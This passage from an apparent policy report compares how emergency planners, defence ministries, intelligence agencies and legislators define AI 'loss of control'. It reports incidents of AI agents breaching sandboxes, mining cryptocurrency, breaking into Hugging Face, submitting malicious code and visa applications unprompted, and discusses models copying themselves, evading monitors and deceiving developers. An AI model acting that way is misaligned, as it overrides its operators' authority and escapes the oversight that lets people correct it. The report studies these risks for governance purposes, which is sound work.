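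These figures are far below the top of the British scale. A $200 million flood would be a national-level event in the American assessment, but its economic cost would fall far below the catastrophic level in Britain. Neither government is wrong, because the American figure was used to decide which events to study, while the British scale ranks risks already on the list. But an official who hears that an AI incident has "met the national threshold" would need to ask which threshold was meant.

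A later American law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, sets a much higher bar. It required the federal government to assess risks that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale, as well as risks of human extinction, over the next 30 years. RAND researchers carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and published it in 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covers AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. Like the British guide, it considers the possibility that AI could make other catastrophes worse, but it also considers the possibility that AI could leave humanity disempowered, which goes much further than anything in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

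The 30-year period and the higher threshold solve two of the problems in the matrix. The first lets an assessor consider a risk that grows with the technology, and the second lets them include extreme outcomes. But the higher threshold also excludes smaller disasters. The week-long cloud shutdown would be a national emergency, but it would not set back civilisation, so it would fall outside the definition in the 2022 law. A country that used only the American catastrophic assessment could have no plan for such a shutdown.

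President Trump's executive order *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) called for a new National Risk Register covering "natural and malign risks" to American infrastructure. Read literally, that phrase excludes a misaligned AI agent, which is neither a natural hazard nor a person with bad intentions. Officials could interpret it more loosely, and would have to do so to include ordinary industrial accidents.

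### China and two European registers

China has gone further than Britain in putting AI into general emergency planning. In February 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a new National Emergency Response Plan that names AI safety incidents among the emergencies officials should prepare for. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an "AI safety incident" can be an accident or an attack. This avoids one difficulty with the British matrix, but officials still have to work out what happened before they can respond.

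The Chinese plan grades emergencies at four levels, from "general" to "especially major", and the level affects who takes charge. Counties normally handle the lowest level, cities the next, and provinces the two highest. This works well for an emergency in one place, such as a factory explosion. An emergency caused by an AI agent spreading through data centres in several provinces would be harder to assign, and it might rise two levels while local officials were still assessing it.

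In September 2025 China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, added guidelines for incidents involving generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The guidelines sort these incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. A company can therefore classify an incident and start a response without deciding whether it amounts to loss of control in the international report's sense. Because the guidelines are for providers of generative AI services, they fit a public chatbot better than an experimental agent that escapes from a laboratory before its release.

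Switzerland and the Netherlands use methods closer to the British one, but with differences that would help planners assess loss of control. In *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2020*, the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection estimated how often accidents and natural disasters happen, but judged deliberate acts by how plausible they are. An assessor who can't meaningfully estimate how often an AI agent would escape could still rate how plausible an escape is, although Swiss officials designed that scale for human attackers. The Swiss also describe each hazard at three intensities. For loss of control, those could be an agent that engineers contain within hours, the week-long cloud shutdown, and a case with no clear way to regain control. British planners would then not have to use one scenario to represent all three.

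The Dutch method, which a network of research institutes used for the government's 2022 national security risk analysis, has a higher top band, for more than 10,000 deaths or €50 billion in costs. That band still covers both a very large disaster and the end of civilisation. But the method also scores damage to the democratic system, so an assessor could use it to rate a gradual handover of government decisions to AI, even if nobody died and the economy grew.

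## Defence ministries

Armed forces worried about losing control of their machines long before AI agents existed. For a defence ministry, control means that a commander can direct the force's own systems and stop them. Its officials mainly want to know that a weapon will attack what its commander intends and nothing else. Emergency planners, by contrast, care about how much damage an escaped AI system could do to the country, whoever built it.

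### The older meanings of loss of control

Stix and colleagues found that official documents use "loss of control" for enemy takeovers of weapons, compromised information, accidents in air combat, and interference with command and control. Command and control is the arrangements through which commanders give orders and learn what is happening.

Apart from the accidents, these cases usually involve an outsider who takes over or disrupts something that belongs to the force, so the usual protections are locks, codes and encryption. In the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, by contrast, nobody controls the system. Measures that keep outsiders away do little to stop the system itself, particularly if it already has the passwords it needs.

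The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, originally used the phrase in the older sense. Its 2012 version required developers to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), refers to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". The new wording is broader, because an enemy can jam a drone without taking it over, but in both versions the threat comes from an outsider.

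### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that this definition has not changed since 2012. It includes weapons that an operator can override, and it applies whether or not the weapon uses AI.

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A missile is semi-autonomous if it homes in on a particular formation of tanks that its operator picked. It is autonomous if the operator sends it to find and attack any tank of a certain model, because a general type of target doesn't count as a selection. Other groups draw the distinction differently. Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, warns that the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning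 and that people routinely confuse the narrower categories.

The directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", which are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. An unintended engagement can happen without any loss of control, for instance if an operator enters the wrong coordinates and a missile that is working correctly hits a school. Loss of control can also occur without an unintended engagement, as when a crew can't recall a drone but it destroys the right target.

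The directive covers weapons that fail without enemy interference. Its definition of failure includes a system's inability to perform as its designers intended, and it lists possible causes such as coding errors, jamming and unexpected situations on the battlefield. The list is open-ended, so misalignment could count as a cause. Developers have to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level rather than the lowest possible level, which would require a weapon that never fires.

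The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who says that this requirement does not mean manual control. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. All the human judgement can therefore come before the weapon selects a target.

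The directive partly makes up for this by limiting what happens next. A weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Trained operators must also have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before forces use them. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research joins them for the first and the Under Secretary for Acquisition for the second.

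At the first review, the officials check the design and the test plans. At the second, they check that the weapon has performed reliably under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If developers later substantially change its algorithms, targets or operating environment, the weapon needs new reviews.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. A 2025 law requires the department to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days and give its reasons. The table below applies the directive's rules to some examples.

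| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that finds and attacks enemy vehicles by itself | Yes | Yes |
| A crewed ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision | Yes | No, because it is for local defence |
| A missile that homes in on a target its operator selected | Yes | No, because it is semi-autonomous |
| An unarmed surveillance drone | No | No |
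| A military AI agent that breaks into enemy computers | No, because it is a cyber capability | No |
| A chatbot that suggests targets to an officer | Probably not, unless it counts as part of a weapon system | Probably not |
| A company's AI model that escapes from its servers | No | No |

The exclusion of cyber capabilities matters for loss of control because an escaped AI agent would probably do much of its damage through computer networks. Targeting software also fits awkwardly under the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues for treating the kill chain (the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring more software under the directive, but only software that helps forces attack something.

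### The 2026 revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no updated version appears to be public.

The memorandum comes closer than the directive to the civilian idea of loss of control. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. It also calls for steerability, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what AI researchers call alignment. But its definition of AI incident response covers only degraded performance and lost or leaked data, so it might not cover an agent that escaped from a test by performing better than expected.

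The memorandum also conflicts with one civilian safeguard, a developer's ability to shut down its model remotely. It tells officials to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Remote shutdown is a form of human control in the international report's terms, but to a commander it is a way for an outsider to switch off equipment in the middle of a battle. Although this worry is reasonable, the developer may be the first to notice that its model is misbehaving, and would then have to persuade the military to act.

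In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Democratic Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried revision could lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians. He also worried that adversaries might manipulate poorly tested systems to trigger such incidents, so that host countries would restrict American access to bases and airspace. An adversary could do this without taking control of the weapon.

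Congress may put its own version of the rules into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate committee's draft defence act for 2027 explains what "appropriate levels of human judgment" should involve. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe mechanism. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

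The House version is less detailed. Basumallik and colleagues report that it would give the department a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and terminates each use of force. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the act by mid-October.

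Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganising to use more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. The command may therefore be set up before the rules for its weapons are settled.

### British policy

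Britain's Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in June 2022, together with a policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The statement sets out five principles for military AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The responsibility principle requires the ministry to establish who is responsible for a system and how people will control it throughout its life.

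For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the ministry requires "context-appropriate human involvement". A person can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon in real time or, in some cases, by setting limits on its operation in advance. This leaves about as much to the judgement of the people applying it as the American test does.

In November 2024 the ministry turned the principles into internal rules on "dependable" AI, known as Joint Service Publication 936. Senior officers in the ministry's main organisations are responsible for following these rules. The rules apply to AI across defence, not just weapons, so they cover some systems that Directive 3000.09 excludes, such as unarmed drones. But they only cover AI that the armed forces develop, buy or use, so they would not give the ministry a role if a civilian company lost control of its model.

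### Advanced AI in the American defence acts

The U.S. Congress sets defence policy each year through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the Department of Defense to set up a senior committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair the committee, and its members include the deputy heads of the armed services.

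The committee must plan for systems more advanced than any that exist, up to and including artificial general intelligence, a term the section doesn't define. It has to forecast the technology's development and propose safeguards for the department's own use. Congress specifically asked it to assess whether commanders could maintain oversight and whether people could override the AI. The committee must also study how America's adversaries might use advanced AI and how to defend against it.

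These duties cover the United States military's AI and AI that an enemy uses. They do not mention a model that escapes from an American company and is not being used by anyone. The committee could examine this case when it considers future risks. Its report is due by 31 January 2027, and Congress requires the committee to publish the unclassified part.

The committee may have little capacity to do so. Basumallik and colleagues point out that it has no dedicated staff or budget and might meet only three or four times before the deadline. As of 30 June, no public document showed whether it had been set up.

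Another part of the same act requires a standard method for assessing the department's AI models. The method is due in June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. The act defines these as systems with at least 500 users a year, and excludes those used only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues observe that the most powerful models might have few users. If an experimental model escaped from a military laboratory, the department might not have been required to assess it.

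Congress has also acted to protect frontier models outside the military. According to Lawfare, another section of the 2026 act requires the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by other countries. This follows the older defence meaning, in which the threat is a foreign state.

No American defence law or presidential memorandum of 2025 or 2026 appears to treat a general-purpose model escaping its developer as a defence problem in its own right. Secret documents might, since NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex. In March 2026, With Honor, an American group that works with veterans in Congress, listed a proposal for the 2027 act that would make the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsible for addressing "threats posed by artificial general intelligence" (With Honor, 2026). This would come closer, because the wording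 is broad enough to include a model that has escaped from anyone.

### What the military approach does well

The best argument for the military approach is that it makes particular people responsible. Officials have to approve an autonomous weapon, and a commander has to answer for using it. British emergency planners, by contrast, have not publicly named a department to lead on loss of control. Clear military responsibility matters more because civilian rules may not apply. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

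The requirements are also fairly easy to test. Engineers can check whether a drone stays within a set area, whether it stops if it can't stay there, and whether a trained operator can turn it off. Developers of civilian agents could adopt the same rule of stopping or asking before exceeding set limits. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project without stopping or asking first.

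Armed forces also have long experience with dangerous equipment and with opponents who want it to fail. They test weapons against enemies who adapt, which prepares them well for AI agents that might also adapt. But this experience helps only if leaders are willing to wait for the tests. In a January 2026 AI strategy memo, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

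The approach works less well for general-purpose models, even inside the military. Under the department's principles, AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses", so that testers know what to test. A missile has such uses, but a frontier model can do tasks as different as writing software and planning fuel deliveries. Companies also release new models several times a year, and each could differ enough from the last to need a new review if it were part of an autonomous weapon.

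### Harm without a weapon or an enemy

An AI system can do serious military harm without attacking a target. Suppose an agent corrupts the fuel records at an air base, so the aircraft can't fly and the commander loses the use of the force. There has been no unintended engagement, and the Pentagon would probably treat this as a cybersecurity incident. The Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office's *Pathway to AI Readiness* advises units to identify cybersecurity risks, prepare for AI security incidents and find out which official can authorise a system. Those steps could help the unit restore the records, but it would still need to work out why the agent corrupted them.

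Control can also weaken while the chain of command looks intact. An officer who approves hundreds of AI recommendations a day may stop checking them properly, especially if they are usually right. The officer can still refuse, and the weapon still attacks only what a person has selected, so it remains semi-autonomous under the directive. The steering committee's work on commanders' oversight could address this problem, but a test of the weapon alone would not reveal it.

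The largest omission is civilian models. If one copied itself onto rented servers in several countries, no commander could recall it and there might be no enemy to deter. A defence ministry might have the best people for tracking it down, but the servers would belong to cloud companies, some in allied countries. Striking the servers could mean attacking an ally, so the ministry would probably need the companies and their governments to shut them down.

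## Intelligence and cyber security agencies

Intelligence agencies usually treat a threat as an actor with both the intent and the capability to do harm. In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer expressed perceived threat as estimated capability times estimated intent. A friendly country with nuclear weapons scores close to zero, and so does a hostile group with no weapons. Analysts seldom calculate a number, but they follow the same logic when they pick an actor and then try to learn what it wants and what it can do.

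When these agencies assess a threat by intent and capability, they normally treat AI as part of somebody's capability. A state, criminal gang or terrorist group has the intent, and AI makes it more dangerous. This approach works well for misuse, but it does not obviously cover an AI system that acts against its own operators.

### AI as somebody's tool

The American intelligence agencies' March 2025 Annual Threat Assessment groups threats by actor, starting with criminals and terrorists, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It discusses AI mainly as something these actors want or use. The agencies judged that China planned to overtake the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, and that its armed forces would probably use language models for deception and fake news.

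Cyber security agencies have taken a similar view. Canada's national cyber threat assessment for 2025 and 2026 describes AI as amplifying existing threats. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted in May 2025 that AI would make parts of hacking more effective, but that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027 because skilled people would still be needed. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with no attacker directing them, a kind of incident that forecasts of how attackers will use AI can easily miss.

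### Ireland's assessment

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre has applied the same approach to the government's own use of AI. Its *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the cyber risks that public bodies take on when they deploy AI. The assessment divides threat actors into state-aligned and non-state groups. It lists AI agents among the assets at risk, alongside citizens' data, computer networks and suppliers, and so treats agents mainly as something to protect from hackers.

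Four of the five risk scenarios involve a hostile person or group. State-sponsored attackers tamper with a medical diagnostic tool, a cybercriminal takes over tax agents to issue fraudulent refunds, a disgruntled employee corrupts an electricity company's forecasts, and spies interfere with water quality monitoring. In the other, consultants unwittingly choose a model that favours a foreign state's interests.

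None of the scenarios involves an agent misbehaving on its own, but one of the case studies does. In 2025 the developers of the Agentic Learning Ecosystem reported that an agent had breached its sandbox and started mining cryptocurrency without authorisation. Unusual network activity exposed this behaviour. NCSC-IE treats the incident as a failure to isolate the agent properly, but acknowledges that agents can act outside their assigned objectives.

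The assessment's closest threat type is "excessive agency", which means that an agent has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. The obvious remedy is to remove the excess. That would help whether the agent is misaligned or a criminal has hijacked it, and nobody would have to determine what the agent was trying to do. However, an agent can still misuse the permissions it needs.

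The agency also sent a survey to 77 people in public bodies and received 12 replies. More than 90% of those who replied were concerned about staff using unapproved AI tools. The published results cover nine risks, including data leaks and AI-generated malware, but not an AI agent acting against its operator. The omission is understandable in a guide for organisations that are mostly just starting to use AI. But a department that relied on the guide alone might assume that a misbehaving agent had been hacked and spend the first hours of its investigation looking for the hacker.

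### MI5 and the June 2026 order

The clearest exception comes from MI5, Britain's domestic security service. In his annual threat speech on 16 October 2025, its director general, Sir Ken McCallum, described near-record numbers of terrorism investigations and fast-rising threats from states (reprinted in Hull & Humber Chamber, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, 2025). He first discussed AI as a tool that terrorists use for propaganda and to scout targets, and that states use to manipulate elections and sharpen cyber attacks (Insurance Journal, 2025).

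McCallum also raised a separate future risk from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". The House of Lords Library takes this to mean that MI5 includes loss of control among potential future threats. The Independent reported that McCallum said he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", but thought it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm. He also acknowledged that AI might never "mean" people harm.

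McCallum's last remark departs from the usual formula by accepting that something without intent could still be MI5's business. He didn't say what should replace intent, or give a threshold for when such a system would become a threat. The Cabinet Office's October 2026 wording, about systems that "evade human oversight", is close to MI5's but omits "and control". An agent that evades a monitor but still obeys a shutdown command would therefore meet the Cabinet Office's description but arguably not MI5's.

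A US executive order of June 2026 calls for a classified process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and protects government networks, runs the tests. SOFX's *Trump signs AI order putting NSA at center of pre-release model testing* reports that the results determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then volunteer to give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release.

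These tests measure a model's capability regardless of who or what would use it. A model that is good at breaking into networks scores high whether the likely danger is a criminal using it or the model breaking in unprompted. The tests are therefore useful for assessing loss of control, but they cover only the capability half of the formula.

### Testing the formula on a system with no sponsor

Suppose an analyst has to open a file on the agents that broke into Hugging Face and uses the same headings as for a criminal hacking group.

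| Heading | Criminal group | AI agent with no sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Past attacks and known tools | Test results and logs of its actions |
| Access | Stolen passwords and rented servers | Permissions from its operator, plus any it has taken |
| Intent | Messages, informants and past behaviour | Its apparent goal in this case, and how often it acts this way in tests |
| Sponsor | Perhaps a state that pays or shelters it | None, though a developer is responsible for it |
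| Identity | Names, aliases and locations | A model and version, perhaps running in thousands of copies |
| Ways to stop it | Arrests, sanctions or threats of retaliation | Cutting off its computing power, passwords or network access |

The analyst can assess a model's capability and access quite well. In some ways this is easier than with people, because testers can run another copy of the model and watch what it does. But the model may have capabilities that nobody knows about. Cirrone (2026) reports in *OpenAI co-founder warns AI models are becoming harder to control* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, acknowledged after the July breach that engineers don't always know all of their models' capabilities.

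An AI agent acting on its own has no sponsor to name under the sponsor heading of a threat report, but an analyst might name one anyway. An agent that rents servers in Russia and steals passwords could look a lot like a Russian hacking group. A government that blamed Russia would be accusing the wrong party while the agent carried on. Governments also try to deter hackers with the threat of prison and hostile states with the threat of sanctions, but there is little reason to expect such threats to influence an AI agent.

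Intent is the hardest heading to fill in. If the analyst enters zero because a machine has no hostile purpose, Singer's multiplication gives a threat of zero, however capable the agent is. Hugging Face's experience shows that this can't be right. Dropping intent altogether and treating the agent as a natural hazard, like a flood, would ignore its ability to look for weak passwords.

The insider threat, a category agencies already use, fits better. An insider has legitimate access and uses it in a way that harms the organisation. NCSC-IE defines insiders as typically employees or contractors, and accepts that they can do harm unintentionally. Security officers therefore limit each employee's access and watch for odd behaviour without needing to prove disloyalty first. They could do the same with an AI agent. The comparison weakens once the agent leaves the organisation's network. It also understates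 the scale, because a fault in a model, unlike a single disloyal employee, can be present in every organisation that uses the model.

### Whether measured tendencies can replace intent

Propensity tests like AISI's, which look for unprompted harmful behaviour, seem the natural substitute for assessments of intent. For example, an analyst could write that a model tends to acquire computing power it has no permission to use.

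Repeated test runs of an AI model can give analysts a better estimate of how often something will happen than the evidence they have on people, because they can't put a suspected terrorist through the same situation repeatedly. Anthropic found unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of the AISI test that went wrong in July. If the runs were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval would put the underlying rate between about 11% and 35%, which is imprecise but more than an analyst could usually get from an informant.

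A low propensity for dangerous actions in an AI agent is less reassuring than low intent in a human group, because copies of the agent can carry out far more tasks. If an agent does something dangerous in only one task out of every 100,000, and people give copies of it a million tasks a day, the copies will take ten dangerous actions a day on average. A human group with a very strong intent to attack might manage one attack in several years.

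The rate of harmful actions in a test works less well as a substitute for intent when analysts need to predict what comes next. If they know that a group wants to damage the electricity supply, they know which companies to warn. A rate of 21% doesn't identify the next target, and it applies only to situations like the one in the test. Intent also implies persistence, since a determined attacker who is blocked will try another route. A test that only counts harmful actions won't show whether an AI agent does the same. Testers could measure this by blocking the agent repeatedly and recording how many other routes it tries.

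A new version of a model can also have different tendencies, so last month's figures may describe a version no longer in use. Models may behave differently when they detect a test, although intelligence officers have long experience of sources who may be deceiving them.

An analyst can use measured tendencies in place of intent to estimate how often a system will cause trouble, provided that the tests resemble real use. Tendencies are a much weaker guide to where that trouble will occur or how hard the system will be to stop. An honest threat assessment would call them tendencies, because a minister who reads "intent: high" will reasonably ask whose intent is meant.

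### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name is less specific than it sounds. Although Clayton leads it, the group is closer to a policy committee than an intelligence agency. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

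Trump said the task force was meant to keep America ahead in AI, protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. He did not mention loss of control. IBTimes UK's *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to Win AI Race* (2026) pointed out that the task force's powers were unclear.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that should end around 12 February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report has three areas: "model control and accountability"; cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; and biosecurity and dual-use applications. "Model control" could mean keeping an AI system under human direction or controlling who has access to a model. If the advisers choose the second meaning, the report could focus on theft and barely cover misalignment.

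The task force also plans a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other issues. Breaches, hacks and jailbreaks usually involve a person attacking or misusing a system. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. Unless officials add a category for incidents like this, they will have to go under "other issues".

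The leaders have been firmer about who must act, telling AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But Stan notes that the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, and the task force builds on a voluntary accord, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

### What intelligence agencies can offer

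Suppose a laboratory in a rival country loses control of a model and keeps quiet about it. Safety institutes in other countries can't test the model, and regulators there can't order the laboratory to explain itself. An intelligence agency might still find out, because it can intercept communications, recruit people inside the laboratory and examine foreign networks. If the model has already spread to other countries, the agency may be the only part of government able to trace it.

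Agencies also have practice giving warnings before the evidence is complete. American and British analysts use standard scales that tie words such as "likely" to ranges of probability, so that a minister doesn't have to guess what an analyst meant. They could use the same scales to say how likely it is that an AI agent has copied itself or that a company has really contained it.

The NSA also has the advantage of seeing test results that would be dangerous to publish, such as a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network. Under NSPM-11, the June memorandum on military and intelligence AI, the FBI and Clayton's office must also maintain "deep, proactive" partnerships with AI companies, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. A developer may be more willing to describe an embarrassing escape to an agency that can keep the details secret.

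Cyber security agencies can do some of this work without settling the question of intent, because patching a software flaw stops both criminals and AI agents from exploiting it. The June 2026 order set up a clearinghouse to check software flaws and decide which to patch first. The Treasury leads it in consultation with the NSA and the government's cyber security agency.

These strengths help only if somebody asks for the information. Agencies collect against a list of priorities, and if the list contains only states, gangs and terrorist groups, they may learn of an unreported accident in a foreign laboratory only by luck. The agencies are also keen users of AI. The White House fact sheet on NSPM-11, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls for faster adoption across military and intelligence work. An agency could therefore have to assess the danger from a model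 that its own analysts use every day. It would know the model unusually well, but it would also have a reason to hope that nothing was wrong with it.

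## Regulators and legislators

A legal definition must be clear enough for a company to know in advance when it has a duty, and for a court to decide afterwards whether the company breached it. An intelligence analyst can tell a minister that an AI agent has probably copied itself, but a regulator who wants to fine the company responsible has to show that it broke a rule. The company could fairly object if nobody could have known what the rule meant.

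The main laws require developers to plan for dangerous events and to report some of them, but they don't make it an offence to lose control of a model. A company could therefore break the law even if its models behave perfectly, for instance by never publishing a plan.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The articles of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, define "systemic risk" but not the narrower term "loss of control". A systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the models.

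Capabilities are "high-impact" if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. The accompanying Code of Practice was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties.

The Act's closest reference to loss of control is in a recital, which mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties. The working definition is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. It covers risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

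The "or" in that definition is ambiguous. It could mean that losing any one of the three abilities counts as losing control, or that people must lose all three. Suppose an agent ignores its instructions, but engineers can still switch it off. They have lost control under the first reading but not the second. The first reading makes more sense for a safety rule, because a company should start worrying before the off switch fails, but a company in a dispute would have an obvious reason to prefer the second.

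The definition also depends on what people in general can do, not just the developer. This matters for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public. Their developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers, but the people running those copies usually can.

According to CSET, the Code requires companies to always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. For each risk, a company estimates likelihood and severity, decides whether the level is acceptable, and reduces the risk until it is. A regulator can easily show that a company skipped this process, but it is much harder to show that a company completed every step and then accepted too much risk.

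The Act has a narrower test for incidents. A "serious incident" must lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. Read literally, "irreversible" would rule out the last criterion for the week-long cloud shutdown from the earlier sections, because engineers could restore the service. The shutdown would still qualify if a hospital patient died because of it. The Code partly fills the gap by also covering serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights.

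### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. It applies to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results:

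- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must come from a single incident. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. The definition covers developing and storing a model as well as releasing it, so an experimental model inside a laboratory can pose a catastrophic risk.

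The model must also do one of three things. It can give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It can, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyber attack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it can evade the control of its developer or user. The first is misuse, the second could be misuse or loss of control, and the third is loss of control. The same harm threshold applies to all three.

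The words "developer or user" make California's definition broader than the international report's, which requires an AI system to be outside everyone's control. A model that evades its user could qualify even if the developer can still stop it. The word "evading" also requires the model to do something, so a company that loses access to its own server because of a forgotten password hasn't met the definition.

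The comparison with human crimes is a way around the problem of intent, which intelligence analysts also face. Prosecutors can't easily prove what an AI system meant to do, so the court must imagine a person doing the same thing. But the court must still consider that person's intent. If someone cuts off a hospital's electricity and patients die, whether it is murder depends largely on what that person knew and wanted. Lawyers would probably argue over the AI agent's written reasoning.

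SB 53 has a separate definition for events that a developer must report. A "critical safety incident" can be any of these:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

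The last item doesn't count if the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. It is also the only item that doesn't require any harm.

The law doesn't define "loss of control", although one category of incident depends on the term. The harm conditions also produce odd results. If a model escaped and stole $900 million without hurting anyone, the developer wouldn't have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer, because the loss is below $1 billion. If a model that was out of control caused one person to break a finger, the developer would have to report that. A legislature could reasonably put injuries before money, but this one probably didn't intend a gap this wide.

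### New York's RAISE Act

The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version of New York's frontier AI law in December 2025, on condition that legislators would change it. That version set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. In March 2026 she signed the amended text, which closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text appears to have replaced "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk", which has a threshold for deaths and injuries about half as high.

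The earlier version also treated a model's unrequested behaviour as a "safety incident" if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A developer could therefore have had to report a model that acted on its own even if no one had been hurt. Moving towards California's wording lowered the threshold for a catastrophe but seems to have raised the threshold for reporting some near misses.

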